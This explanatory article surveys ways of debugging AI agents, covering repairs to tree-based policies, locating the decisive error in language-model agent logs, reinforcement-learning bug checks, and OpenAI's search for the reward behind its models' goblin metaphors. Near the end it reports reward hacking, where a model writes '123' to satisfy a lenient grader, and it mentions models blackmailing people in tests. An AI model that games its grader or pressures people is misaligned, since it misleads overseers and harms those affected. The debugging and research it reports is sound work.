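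The number of states still grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them. Another algorithm that Schmalz and Jain consider has an even better worst case, but it starts by listing every failure state and ran out of memory. The practical methods are fast because they usually find a safe cycle or an unavoidable failure after exploring a small part of the task. These methods need a formal model that gives every possible outcome of every action. Engineers can write one for a truck on a line, but writing one for a busy warehouse would be far harder.

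### Repairing the faulty decisions

Once engineers have a list of faulty decisions, they can try to change those and leave the rest of the policy alone. *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning* (Cascioli, Jain and colleagues) does this for policies made of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests to the state to reach a leaf, which holds a score for every action. The policy, which starts with 20 trees, adds up their scores for each action and takes the action with the highest total.

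The repair adjusts the leaf scores as little as possible while changing the policy's decision in every faulty state. Suppose the truck is at position 6 with speed 3, where accelerating scores 1.1, braking 0.9 and keeping the same speed 0.5. Lowering the score for accelerating by slightly more than 0.2 makes the truck brake. If the existing trees can't distinguish between faulty states that need different decisions, the program adds a tree that can.

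The new decision may also be unsafe. If keeping the same speed had scored 0.9 and braking 0.5, the repair would have made the truck keep its speed, which also takes it past the end. The researchers therefore search for unsafe runs, locate and repair the faults, and search again, keeping all earlier faults on the list. When they find no more unsafe runs, a separate program tries to prove that the policy is safe.

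The table shows five of the 21 tasks. "Unsafe starts" is the percentage of tested starting states from which the policy was unsafe, and "Goal reached" is the percentage of runs that reached the goal.

| Task | Unsafe starts, before → after | Goal reached, before → after | Attempt to prove safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beluga (aircraft logistics, 5 jigs) | 100 → 0 | 69.4 → 100 | Succeeded |
| One-way truck line, large | 100 → 1.2 | 0 → 98.8 | Timed out |
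| Follow Car | 22.4 → 0 | 77.6 → 100 | Ran out of memory |
| Two-way truck line, large | 80.9 → 0.3 | 0 → 0 | Timed out |
| Blocksworld, one version | 1.3 → 0 | 91.8 → 37.3 | Timed out |

The repairs also prevented faults that were not on the list. When Cascioli and colleagues penalized only the exact decisions they had found in Follow Car, 22.4% of starts were still unsafe, because the policy made similar mistakes in slightly different states. Changing leaf scores reduced this to 0%, because it affects every state that reaches the same leaves.

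That spillover can also do harm. In Blocksworld, the repaired policy started going around in circles, so it stayed safe but rarely reached the goal. On the large two-way truck line, the policy never reached the goal before or after the repair, which shows that a policy can be safe without being useful.

Six of the 21 repaired policies were proven safe. For most of the others, the proof attempt ran out of time or memory, although the tests showed an improvement. Two tasks ran out of time or memory before the loop finished. The repairs usually took seconds to calculate, but the one for the Beluga task in the table took 45 hours.

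The method relies on each state using only one leaf per decision tree. In a neural network, any weight may influence the decision in any state, so a repair is much harder to confine to particular states. The researchers trained their trees to imitate neural networks, and the repairs apply only to the trees.

### Bad decisions that are not final

Finding a faulty decision doesn't explain why the policy learned to make it. The truck may have accelerated because its reward code gave too much weight to speed, or because training stopped too early. Engineers would still have to rescore the run to tell these causes apart. Changing the leaf scores doesn't change the reward, so the next policy trained on that reward may make the same decision.

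The safety definition also works poorly for mistakes that an agent can undo. Suppose engineers define failure as delivering a parcel to the blue door. The warehouse robot can turn around at any point before it gets there, so under this definition every earlier state is safe and the only fault is the final step to the door, even though the robot started heading the wrong way long before that.

For such cases, engineers can return to the broader test of whether another policy would do better. Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann (2026), in *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing*, take the other policies from earlier stages of the same training. They count a state as a bug if any of these policies does better from it than the policy being tested. Their program can also switch between policies during a run, so it can combine the good parts of several that would each fail alone. The method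 was competitive with the best existing tests, and combining it with them improved on those tests.

The comparison would work for the warehouse robot if an earlier policy still headed for the green door when the doors changed places. If every saved policy had already learned to go east, none would do better, and the test would find no bug.

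## Finding the decisive error in a language-model agent's run

Jain and colleagues can prove that a truck's decision was a mistake because they have a formal model of every outcome of every action. Nobody has such a model for a language-model agent that searches the web, edits files and runs code. When one of these agents fails, engineers usually have only the log of the run, which can contain hundreds of steps.

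A failure also has more possible causes. The agent consists of one or more language models, the prompts that instruct them, a memory, tools such as a search engine, and a program called the harness that connects these parts. The harness determines what the model reads at each step, which tools it can use and when the run ends. In a multi-agent system, several models, or copies of one model with different prompts, also pass work to one another.

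A run can fail even though the model follows its instructions. In an example from *TRACE* (2026), an agent that processes payments reads an outdated instruction file that sets the limit for routine invoices at $50,000, although the company's current limit is $25,000. When a user asks it to pay a $45,000 invoice, the agent sends the invoice to accounts payable instead of the procurement department. The repair is to correct the limit in the file, but the agent also ignored two later warnings that procurement had to approve the payment.

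### The earliest step worth correcting

Shaokun Zhang and colleagues gave the search a precise target in 2025. They looked for the decisive error, the earliest wrong step whose correction would turn failure into success:

t* = min { t : step t is wrong, and correcting it makes the run succeed }

This definition was published with Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs by multi-agent systems. Experts labeled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run.

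*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run from the benchmark in which the agents had to count the films that two rankings share. One agent retrieved a ranking table at step 12. At step 16, another agent compared the rankings but left out the tenth film in the table, *Demon Slayer*, and used the eleventh instead. The symptom appeared at step 19, when the system answered five instead of six. The decisive error was at step 16, because the table already contained the right film.

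Some failed runs have no decisive error by the agent. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) collected 100 failed runs of a tool-using agent and set 12 aside because the agent's behavior had not caused the failure.

The first scores on Who&When were poor. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes early results for locating the decisive step as near random, and *AgenTracer* reports that the accuracy of leading reasoning models was generally below 10%.

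### How well models read logs

The simplest method is to give the log to a language model and ask where the run went wrong. The Who&When benchmark came with three versions of this method, in which the model reads the whole log at once, judges it step by step, or repeatedly decides which half contains the error. Deng and colleagues compared these with four newer methods and their own, DeFA, running all eight on the same language models. The table shows results for five of the methods with the model GLM-5.2, as percentages of runs. The last column covers 300 runs from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro.

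| Method | Right agent | Exact step | Within three steps | Exact step, Who&When Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 62.5 | 17.9 | 68.5 | 69.7 |
| Step by step | 46.7 | 27.2 | 60.9 | 69.0 |
| Repeated halving | 54.9 | 31.5 | 60.9 | 64.3 |
| ErrorProbe | 59.8 | 43.5 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| DeFA | 72.3 | 52.7 | 71.7 | 80.3 |

DeFA first identifies which earlier results each step used, such as a retrieved value used in a calculation. It marks suspicious steps, traces where each one's information came from and how later steps used it, and then asks a model which correction would have made the run succeed. The model's answer is only an estimate, because DeFA never reruns the agent.

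DeFA's lead nearly disappears when an answer within three steps of the error counts as correct. Reading the whole log at once then scores 68.5% against DeFA's 71.7%, and it beat DeFA with one of the other two language models. An engineer who plans to read the surrounding steps may therefore gain little from the more elaborate method. But a margin of three steps is generous in a short run. Among the new runs that In and colleagues collected from the kinds of systems Who&When covers, those from automatically designed systems averaged only eight steps. In an eight-step run, always guessing step 4 would count as correct unless the error was at step 8.

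The decisive error is harder to find in long runs. *SIRCA* (2026) reports that its method had an exact-step accuracy of 44.44% on the automatically designed systems in Who&When, and that every method it compared did worse on the 58 longer runs from hand-built systems.

### Planted errors and the clues they leave

Scores on Who&When Pro are much higher, but its failures are artificial. To make each one, the researchers replayed a successful run exactly up to some step, planted an error there, and let the agent continue. *ReCast* (2026) explains that they kept the run only if the planted error turned success into failure. This method produced 12,326 runs, with labels based on an experiment instead of an expert's opinion.

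The filter is necessary because many errors don't make an agent's run fail. In similar experiments for *VERSE* (2026), only 35.7% of planted faults made a successful run fail. Duplicating a retry loop caused failure in 99.2% of cases, while cutting off part of the context caused it in 0.4%.

Planted errors can be too easy to recognize. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-based classifier that scores each step without seeing the task or the other steps. On Who&When Pro's 311 runs of a text-game agent, the classifier found the planted error every time, while the language model GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8% of runs. On 3,276 runs of another agent, the classifier found it in 95.2%. Finding a decisive error should require comparing steps. For example, if an agent claims that a book is ready to be placed, the claim can be recognized as wrong only from an earlier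 step, which shows that the agent never found the book.

On another benchmark, AFTraj, a classifier of this kind found 65.7% of planted errors but only 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5% respectively. Subject matter may explain part of the contrast, because all the coding failures in that test were planted.

These clues matter most for models trained to attribute failures. In the text game, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the planted error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning identified the error in 310 of the 311 runs. Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small models on the benchmark's labels, and both scored at least 99.7%. They then added plausible reasoning after the error without changing the error. The fine-tuned models lost between 31 and 99 percentage points, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost 4 and 9. The fine-tuned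 models had learned to rely on where the reasoning stopped, much as the driving network had learned to brake in response to the dashboard light.

DeFA uses general-purpose models without this training, so its 80.3% probably doesn't depend on the same cue. But its 52.7% on Who&When is a better guide to its accuracy on failures that nobody planted.

Training can still help. *AgenTracer* describes an 8-billion-parameter model that beat much larger ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, by up to 18.18% on Who&When. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), the model's developers trained it by reinforcement learning on about 2,500 failed runs with labeled steps. They got the labels by planting faults and by counterfactual replay, which means rerunning the agent from a recorded point with one thing changed.

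### Correcting a step and running again

Counterfactual replay directly tests whether a step meets the definition of a decisive error. Engineers restore the state before the suspected step, replace the step with a correct one, and let the agent continue. Several recent methods, including DoVer, work this way. Deng and colleagues list replay methods but include none of them in their comparison, so it doesn't show whether replay would be more accurate than reading the log.

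The difficulty is that the same agent can succeed in one run and fail in the next on identical inputs, as Yan, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *InconLens*, emphasize. A successful replay may therefore be luck. Engineers need to compare two probabilities:

Δₜ = P(success | step t corrected) − P(success | step t kept)

Suppose correcting step 3, the choice of a poor source, raises the chance of success from 40% to 60%, and correcting step 9, a misread number, raises it from 5% to 45%. Step 3 is the earliest step whose correction helps, but correcting step 9 helps twice as much. Under the definition, a correction either saves the run or doesn't, so which step is decisive depends on the threshold chosen for Δₜ.

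Measuring these differences takes a lot of computation. By the usual statistical standards, engineers would need roughly 15 replays of each version to confirm the effect of step 9 and 95 of each to confirm that of step 3. Huang and colleagues tested 15 agent configurations, which averaged between 112,000 and 3.49 million input tokens per run. At the upper figure, the 190 full runs needed to test step 3 would use more than 660 million input tokens, though replays that start partway through would use fewer.

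### Comparing repeated runs

Engineers can also run the unchanged agent many times and compare failed runs with successful ones, as the Ochiai score does for a trained policy's states. A method called FAMAS applies this kind of statistical fault localization to multi-agent systems.

Such comparisons need something that recurs from run to run. A cart balancing a pole returns to the same range of angles thousands of times, but two runs of a language-model agent may reach the same result using different tools in a different order. Yan and colleagues align runs by what the agent has found out. If one run reads a database's structure with a script and another with a query, both have reached the milestone "extracted the database schema". Developers can then look for the first milestone at which successful and failed runs diverge. Yan and colleagues built this as a visual tool and evaluated it through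 a case study and expert interviews, so its accuracy can't be compared with the scores above.

### Testing whether an error recurs in new tasks

An explanation can fit one log and still be wrong about the agent. Huang and colleagues' ProbeAgent, whose checks on task quality came up earlier, tests explanations on new tasks. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads the failed run and writes an explanation with four parts: the wrong or missing action, the point at which it occurred, the condition that triggered it, and a correction. For example, an agent adds up a column of figures but stops without saving the report. The missing action is the save, the trigger is that the task requires a file, and the correction is to write the file.
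2. ProbeAgent builds new tasks, called siblings, that keep the suspected trigger and change the rest. The spreadsheet might become a database, and the report a file in another format.
3. The same agent attempts the siblings, and a language model judges whether the same error recurs. A wrong total would not count, and neither would an attempt to save that failed.

If at least three siblings are available, ProbeAgent classifies the error as agent behavior when it recurs in at least two-thirds of them, as task-specific when it recurs in none, and as weak otherwise.

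Huang and colleagues tested 22 combinations of models and harnesses and collected 1,244 explained failures. They report recurrence results for 239 explanations, of which 119 reached sibling testing before the search budget ran out:

| Result | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Recurred in no sibling | 48 |
| Recurred in some, but fewer than two-thirds | 26 |
| Recurred in at least two-thirds | 20 |
| Fewer than three siblings tested | 25 |

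Of the 94 explanations with enough siblings, about half never recurred and about a fifth met the standard for agent behavior. An engineer who changed an agent after every plausible explanation of a log would often be fixing something that happened once.

The categories are rough, however, because the same tendency can receive any of the three labels by chance. Suppose an agent makes an error in 20% of attempts whenever the trigger is present, and ProbeAgent gives it three attempts at each of three siblings. A sibling counts if the error recurs at least once, so ProbeAgent would label the error agent behavior 48% of the time, weak 38% and task-specific 13%.

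Recurrence also doesn't prove that the suspected trigger caused the error, because every sibling contains the trigger. An agent that often stops too early, whether or not the task requires a file, would produce the same result. A control task without the trigger would distinguish the two explanations.

ProbeAgent then groups failures with similar causes and describes each group. These groups can be much more specific than standard categories. In one analysis of 961 failures, the 264 that a standard classification would call "incomplete" fell into 163 groups, including failures where the agent planned an action without taking it and failures where it kept researching until time ran out. Two human annotators accepted 90.0% of the descriptions they checked and rejected 83.3% of similar but wrong ones.

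### Blaming a part of the harness

To repair the system, engineers need to know which component to change as well as which step went wrong. *HarnessForge* (Chen, Lv and colleagues, 2026) divides the harness into three modules: planning, which covers how the agent breaks up a task and when it stops; action, which covers its tools and roles; and memory, which covers what it stores and retrieves. A separate language model reads the harness's design and a selection of failed runs, then writes a report that attributes the failures to these modules. It also proposes revised harnesses, and HarnessForge tests them on progressively larger sets of tasks and keeps the best. Finally, HarnessForge fine-tunes the agent's own model on successful runs with each new harness.

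On one tool-use benchmark, a small model improved in this way completed 76% of tasks, compared with 45% for the best method that changed only the harness and 64% for the best that trained only the model. These are good results for the whole procedure, but they are weak evidence that the fault reports are right. Because HarnessForge discards revisions that don't help, it can improve an agent even if many reports blame the wrong module.

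Sometimes neither the model nor the harness is faulty by itself. Chen and colleagues point out that an elaborate harness may fail because the model can't follow it reliably, even though a stronger model could. The engineer can then simplify the harness or train the model, depending on which one the specification treats as fixed.

One error can also look like faults in several agents. *Multi-Agent Harness Optimization Across Node, Edge, and Graph* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that leaves the year off a revenue figure and passes it to other agents, which then compare revenues from different years. Diagnosing each agent separately would find several faults. The paper's method identifies the information each failed decision needed and traces back to where that information first went missing, so all these symptoms lead to the missing year. It merges diagnoses only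 when the log supports a common cause.

Changing one component while keeping the others the same is a more direct test. If an error persists when the same model runs in a different harness, the model becomes the more likely cause. Huang and colleagues compared nine pairs of agents that differed only in their harness or model version. Four of the nine pairs (44%) shared at least one group of failures, compared with 14.4% of other pairs.

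### When several steps could be decisive

Even without randomness, the decisive error may not be the most useful one to fix. Suppose an agent misreads a price at step 5, and a second agent, whose job is to check prices, approves the misread price at step 9. Correcting either step would make the run succeed, so step 5 is the decisive error by definition because it came first. But if the checker approves everything, the fault at step 9 will cause more failures.

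If two unrelated errors each spoil the answer, the run still fails when only one is corrected, so no step is decisive. The warehouse robot with a wrong reward and a color-swapping camera had the same problem. A newer benchmark, LongRCA, avoids it with a different definition. *CoLFA* (2026) says that LongRCA's target is the earliest step that introduces an error leading to the failure, provided that no later step corrects the error. LongRCA would therefore label the first of the two errors, and the same method could score differently on the two benchmarks.

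Experts also disagree about which steps contribute to a failure. In and colleagues had three experts independently examine 289 failed runs and mark every step that contributed to the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, all three marked only 16.2%, and just one marked 56.1%. Some disagreements came from different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. For example, an expert who expects the agents to search the web first will blame different steps than one who accepts starting with code.

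Agreement was much higher in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), where three annotators identified the critical error in each run. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.91 for runs on the τ²-Bench benchmark, which averaged 29 steps, and 0.67 for coding runs, which averaged 120. Asking for one critical error probably helped, because annotators who mark every contributing step also have to decide which errors are too minor to mark.

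Earlier benchmarks made language models look worse than they are, according to In and colleagues, who instead score a model on whether it gives the highest ranks to the steps that most experts blamed. A perfect score is 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on runs from automatically designed systems and 0.44 on the longer runs from hand-built ones, against 0.31 and 0.13 for random rankings. The score on the longer runs is still far from perfect, so disagreement among experts can't fully explain the low scores on earlier benchmarks.

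People can agree on which step was the decisive error and still not know why the model took it. In the film-counting run, the agent had *Demon Slayer* in its table but left it out of the count. It might have lost its place in a long table, or training might have rewarded quick answers over careful ones. The log is consistent with both explanations, and correcting step 16 would fix that answer without making the same mistake less likely in the next run.

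## How engineers debug reinforcement learning programs

The methods so far start from a trained agent that misbehaves. Developers often face an earlier problem, in which training ends without an error message but the agent has learned little or nothing. A mistake in the code rarely stops the program, because the network keeps adjusting to whatever numbers it receives. *Debugging RL, Without the Agonising Pain* therefore advises developers to assume they have a bug before they change hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). walkinglabs' *Appendix A*, a debugging guide for an open course, explains that each changed setting adds a variable and makes the original problem harder to locate.

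### Checks by hand

A good first check is to run the program on a problem so small that the developer knows the answer. Ordinary practice tasks such as CartPole are too complicated for this. According to Andy Jones's debugging guide, which tsvikas, in *Gym debugging enviroments from Andy Jones's blog*, turned into code, they give at best a noisy indication of whether the program works. AgileRL's *Debugging Reinforcement Learning*, the documentation of a training library, provides five kinds of much smaller "probe" environments:

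| Probe | What the agent must learn | What a failure implicates |
|---|---|---|
| One observation, and the reward is always 1 | The observation's value is 1 | The value network's loss |
| The reward depends on the observation | Each observation's value | The value network's learning |
| As above, but the reward needs discounting | The discounted values | The discounting |
| One observation, and the reward depends on the action | The best action | The policy's loss or updates |
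| The best action depends on the observation | The best action in each case | The overall algorithm, the batching or the hyperparameters |

A program that passes the first two probes and fails the third probably discounts rewards incorrectly. If the discount factor γ is 0.95 and a reward of 1 is delayed by one step, the first observation should have a value of 0.95.

Engineers use probes to test the learner on tasks where the best return is obvious, which it rarely is in larger tasks. Passing these tests rules out faults only in the training code, not in the policies it later produces.

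Other checks can implicate the other components:

- **Inspecting a few steps.** The developer prints the observations and end-of-episode signals and compares them with what happened in the simulator. A mismatch implicates the observation or the environment. PyTorch's *Things to consider when debugging RL* also recommends watching the agent, which can reveal an exploit that the learning curve hides. It warns that flipping training images, a common trick in image recognition, may reverse the correct action too.
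- **Plotting each part of the reward.** A robot's total reward may rise because a bonus for smooth movement outweighs the reward for delivering parcels. That implicates the reward.
- **Plotting the policy's entropy.** Entropy is high when the policy spreads its choices evenly and low when it nearly always picks the same action. An early collapse suggests too little exploration. Entropy that never falls suggests that the policy isn't learning, but a reward that is the same for every action would produce the same plot.
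- **Plotting the value error.** This is the gap between the predicted and the actual return. If it stays large, the value network may be faulty, or the observations may lack information that the prediction needs.
- **Running a trusted implementation on the same task.** If it learns, the developer's own learning code is the likely culprit. If it fails too, suspicion shifts to the reward, the observation or the environment.
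- **Repeating the run with other seeds.** This separates faults from bad luck. Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues (2023), in *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults*, trained 20 healthy agents on CartPole with the algorithm DQN. They averaged 414 points with a standard deviation of 143, so one poor run would have meant very little. With another algorithm, PPO, all 20 agents scored 500.

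### The faults that developers report

Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues (2021), in *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs*, read 329 Stack Overflow questions and 432 closed GitHub issues to find out which mistakes people make in practice. They removed general programming errors, faults in the frameworks and cases with no clear cause, which left 27 faults of 11 types. They then asked 19 developers and researchers whether they had encountered each type.

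| Category | Types of fault | Respondents who had met each type |
|---|---|---|
| Interacting with the environment | Not advancing it to the next state; missing the end of an episode; not resetting or closing it | 37%, 58%, 63% |
| Exploring | No exploration; a poor exploration rate | 89%, 89% |
| Updating networks | Wrong update rule; wrong update frequency; wrong network or parameters updated; wrong gradients | 89%, 84%, 84%, 68% |
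| Output layer | Wrong output; wrong activation function | 47%, 58% |

Missing exploration worried the respondents most, and 63% called it both serious and hard to fix. In the paper's opening example, a CartPole agent's reward stayed low because its developer had forgotten to make it try random actions.

None of the taxonomy's 11 fault types is a wrong reward. Three respondents raised how developers define a problem, including its reward, but Nikanjam and colleagues considered this not directly related to faults in programs. Excluding it is sensible in a study of code, but it matters here because others built their tools on this taxonomy. The researchers' own tool, DRLinter, looks for these faults by analyzing a program's code without running it. On 21 faulty programs, 15 with planted faults and 6 from real cases, it found 75% of the faults and raised no false alarms.

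A later taxonomy, *μPRL* (Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024), does include the reward. The paper analyzed 2,787 posts and listed 48 types of fault, including reward functions that don't cover everything the agent might do, states that lack crucial information, and wrongly set end-of-episode signals.

### Rules that link symptoms to causes

Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer*, automated many of the manual checks. RLExplorer runs alongside training and records rewards, actions, states, network weights and settings such as the exploration rate. Its rules describe how these should change in healthy training, and when a record breaks a rule, RLExplorer prints a warning with probable causes. Four of the rules are:

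| Symptom | Rule | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible values | The environment returns infinite or undefined numbers when the agent acts at random | A badly designed environment or a missing end state |
| Repeated actions | The agent takes the same action more than 10 times | The agent is stuck with a mediocre policy |
| Abrupt changes in output | On a fixed set of inputs, the network's outputs differ by more than 0.1 between updates (measured as KL divergence) | New observations that differ sharply from earlier ones |
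| Episodes cut short | Late in training, episodes reach the step limit while the average reward is below a tenth of the maximum | A step limit that is too low |

The researchers took the thresholds from earlier work or tuned them by trial and error. Users can change them, and some will have to. For example, a correctly working warehouse robot that drives straight to a door 12 steps away takes the same action 12 times, which could trigger the second rule.

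Bouchoucha and colleagues reproduced 11 programs from Stack Overflow with a total of 12 known faults. RLExplorer diagnosed 10 of the faults (83%) and made the programs take 16% longer to run on average. One of the two faults it missed was a wrong calculation of the discounted reward. It warned that the agent was still uncertain and its reward too low, so it detected a problem without locating the fault.

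The 83% mostly measures how well the rules recognize faults already in the taxonomy. The test programs come from the same forum as much of the taxonomy, and one is the CartPole program that Nikanjam and colleagues used as their opening example. They also couldn't measure the false alarm rate, because forum posts seldom mention every fault in a program.

Fifteen people with experience of reinforcement learning tested RLExplorer on a CartPole program with five planted faults, whose locations the researchers had marked. They worked by hand for 15 minutes and then used the tool for another 10. They diagnosed an average of 0.87 faults by hand, and six of them diagnosed none. With the tool they diagnosed another 3.13 on average, 3.6 times as many as by hand.

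RLExplorer very likely helped, but the ratio is hard to trust. Everyone worked by hand first, so they knew the program better by the time they got the tool, and no comparison group continued by hand for the last 10 minutes. On the other hand, faults a participant had already found by hand could not be credited to the tool. All five faults were in the learner: two kinds of bad starting values, two misuses of a second network that stabilizes training, and exploration that faded too fast. The study therefore doesn't show whether RLExplorer helps people distinguish a faulty learner from a faulty reward or environment.

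### Faults that a learning curve hides

*Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs* (2026) examines how well automatic diagnosis carries over to new programs. It notes that techniques that learn fault patterns from data are usually scored on programs that also supplied their training examples. It compares such scores with scores on programs held back from training, using 5,542 training records with planted faults from 38 deep learning programs.

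Other new tools check one thing thoroughly. In *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, Gou and Lu (2026) studied the connection between the environment and the trainer, which is the code that collects experience and updates the policy. These often run as separate programs or on separate machines, and a value can change on the way between them without causing an error. In four simulated control tasks, they planted outdated, zeroed, swapped or rounded values, false episode ends and skipped steps.

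Learning curves revealed few of these faults. Unless every value was wrong, a test for minimum improvement caught at most 10% of faulty runs, and comparing the final return with those of ten healthy runs caught at most 21%. Ordinary variation between seeds hid the rest. In HalfCheetah, for example, changing one value shifted the final return by a median of 85 points, while the returns of healthy runs had a standard deviation of 146.

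Gou and Lu also recorded every step on both sides of the connection and compared the two records. This "step ledger" caught all 585 faulty runs in which they used it, identified the step and the value that had changed, and raised no false alarms in 81 healthy runs. They report the added training time for only one task, where the median increase was 3%. The difference between the two records works like a residual in control engineering, but computing it requires no model of the task.

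Most of the hidden faults did little harm to the policy. Of 728 faulty runs that passed both tests of the learning curve, 723 produced policies that scored no more than three standard deviations below healthy ones. But such faults can make an experiment's log worthless. When every reward in the Pendulum task became zero, the log showed a return of 0, the best possible score, while the policies' true scores were between −1,196 and −1,639.

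Published software has contained similar faults. Version 1.3 of Gymnasium, a library of environments, had a mode that left the first reward out of its statistics for most episodes. Tianshou, a training library, once dropped the rewards an agent earned while its opponent was moving. The ledger can reveal a reward that changes or disappears at the connection, but not one that the environment calculates wrongly, because both records then contain the same wrong number.

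### Planting faults to test the tests

Gou and Lu's experiment is a form of mutation testing, which measures how well a set of tests detects faults. Developers make copies of a program, called mutants, plant a fault in each, and run the tests on them. A test that detects the fault "kills" the mutant, and the mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

For small problems in which the agent stores its values in a table, the scores are high. Ghaffari (2024), in *Testing and Symbolic Analysis For Reinforcement Learning*, wrote tests that check general properties on many automatically generated inputs. One requires that braking never makes a forward-moving car go backward. Another applies to an agent that explores by choosing at random with probability ε, and otherwise takes the action it rates highest. With |A| actions to choose from, it should depart from its top-rated action with probability

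ε(|A| − 1)/|A|

If ε is 0.1 and there are four actions, an ε-greedy agent picks a non-greedy action 7.5% of the time. The tests detected between 73% and 100% of the mutants (copies of the program with deliberately introduced faults) across eight problems, and at least 90% in six of them. In most cases, the tests that work for any problem detected more than 48% by themselves.

Neural networks complicate the method, because two healthy agents with different seeds also behave differently. Tambon and colleagues trained 20 healthy and 20 mutated agents for each planted fault and compared three definitions of a kill. With PPO on CartPole, there were 12 mutants:

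- Six died if a kill required the mutated agent to earn less than 90% of its healthy partner's average reward in at least 80% of the pairs.
- Eight died under a statistical comparison of the two groups' rewards.
- Ten died under a test of whether healthy and mutated groups differed more than two healthy groups did.

A mutant that added random noise to the reward at every step survived all three. Surviving mutants don't necessarily mean the tests failed, since the agent may have learned just as well despite the fault.

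The choice of test cases also matters. Thomas and colleagues compared easy starting positions, from which a healthy agent stays firmly in control, with hard ones that a neural network had selected as likely to cause failure. They left out mutants they could not distinguish from the original using training data and mutants that failed almost everywhere. The table shows the average mutation score in four of their eight experiments.

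| Task | Algorithm | Easy starts | Hard starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | DQN | 66% | 71% |
| LunarLander | PPO | 8% | 73% |
| Parking | SAC | 20% | 95% |
| Humanoid | SAC | 0% | 17% |

A developer who tests a lunar lander only from easy starting positions would miss most of these faults. In Humanoid, a simulated walking robot, even hard starting positions expose few of them. The tool can insert eight kinds of fault, all of them poor training settings, such as a bad discount factor or too few training steps. It does not insert wrong rewards, although the taxonomy lists them.

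### Rules compared with formal diagnosis

Reiter contrasted his theory with expert systems like MYCIN, and RLExplorer is much closer to MYCIN. RLExplorer's rules run in seconds or minutes on an ordinary training job, and the developer doesn't have to describe the whole system or decide how close a policy's return must be to the best possible. This usually makes it a better choice than Reiter's approach for a developer whose agent has learned nothing.

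But a warning is weaker evidence than one of Reiter's conflicts, because a healthy run can trigger it. Bouchoucha and colleagues acknowledge that one symptom, such as fluctuating entropy, may have several causes, and that their links from warnings to causes may not always hold. Formal diagnosis would keep every component that could explain the symptom as a candidate, including one that fails in a way nobody has seen before, while a rule covers only the causes its author thought of.

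Both the rules and the manual checks mainly detect failures to learn, so a program can pass them and still produce unwanted behavior. Suppose the warehouse robot gets a reward for any door instead of only the right one. The return rises, the entropy falls, the value error shrinks and every seed gives the same result. A trusted implementation learns the same behavior, which makes the program look even more reliable. Watching the robot might reveal the fault, and the rescoring test would, but both require someone to know which door is right.

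A model can get a perfect score on one of AgileRL's probes for language models without using the prompt. The prompt is a single digit, which determines whether the correct answer is 1, 2 or 3. The model earns the full reward if the correct digit appears anywhere in its answer, so a model that always writes "123" succeeds every time. Some of AgileRL's test scripts also count exact matches, and this model would score zero on that measure.

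## Tracing a language model's habits to its rewards and training data

When a model writes "123" to satisfy a lenient grader, the habit is easy to trace because the model trained on a single reward. A commercial language model trains on many rewards and millions of examples over several stages, and an unwanted habit can come from any of them without showing up in a learning curve. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI published an account of its search for the source of its models' goblin metaphors, and Anthropic published one of its search for the reason its models blackmailed people in tests.

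### Following the goblins

The habit became noticeable with GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly familiar, and when OpenAI checked its verbal tics, it found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT after the launch and "gremlin" 52% more common. These increases didn't seem alarming, but OpenAI investigated again after a bigger rise with GPT-5.4.

The first clue was that goblin mentions were concentrated in one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, each described to the model in a hidden instruction called a system prompt. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest. A general internet fashion for goblins would have spread the mentions more evenly. The concentration didn't yet implicate training, because the Nerdy prompt itself asked for playful language and its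 users may have asked more often about fantasy games.

The engineers then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the creature outputs higher. This is a form of the rescoring test, and because each comparison stays within one task, the topic can't explain the result. But an answer that mentions a goblin may also be more playful throughout, and the reward may have favored the playfulness. Replacing only the creature with a plainer metaphor and rescoring the answer would show which one the reward favored. The difference matters for the repair because a reward for playfulness in general could produce a new tic after the goblins were gone. OpenAI later found that its models also mentioned raccoons, trolls,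 ogres and pigeons too often.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, which didn't explain why the model mentioned goblins in other conversations. OpenAI tracked goblin mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. The prompt alone therefore can't be the cause. The habit most likely spread from the rewarded condition to the rest, although a second reward that favored creatures under every prompt would produce the same pattern.

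Finally, a search of GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". These examples could have passed the habit from one model to the next. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

The evidence that the reward is at fault is persuasive because the audit and the training curves are different kinds of evidence and they agree. But OpenAI doesn't report the most direct test, which is to retrain the same model without the Nerdy reward and change nothing else. Its fix for later models both removes the reward and filters out examples with creature words, so if the goblins disappear, nobody will know how much each change contributed. Training a small model four times, with and without the reward on both filtered and unfiltered data, could separate the two effects.

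### Three explanations for blackmail

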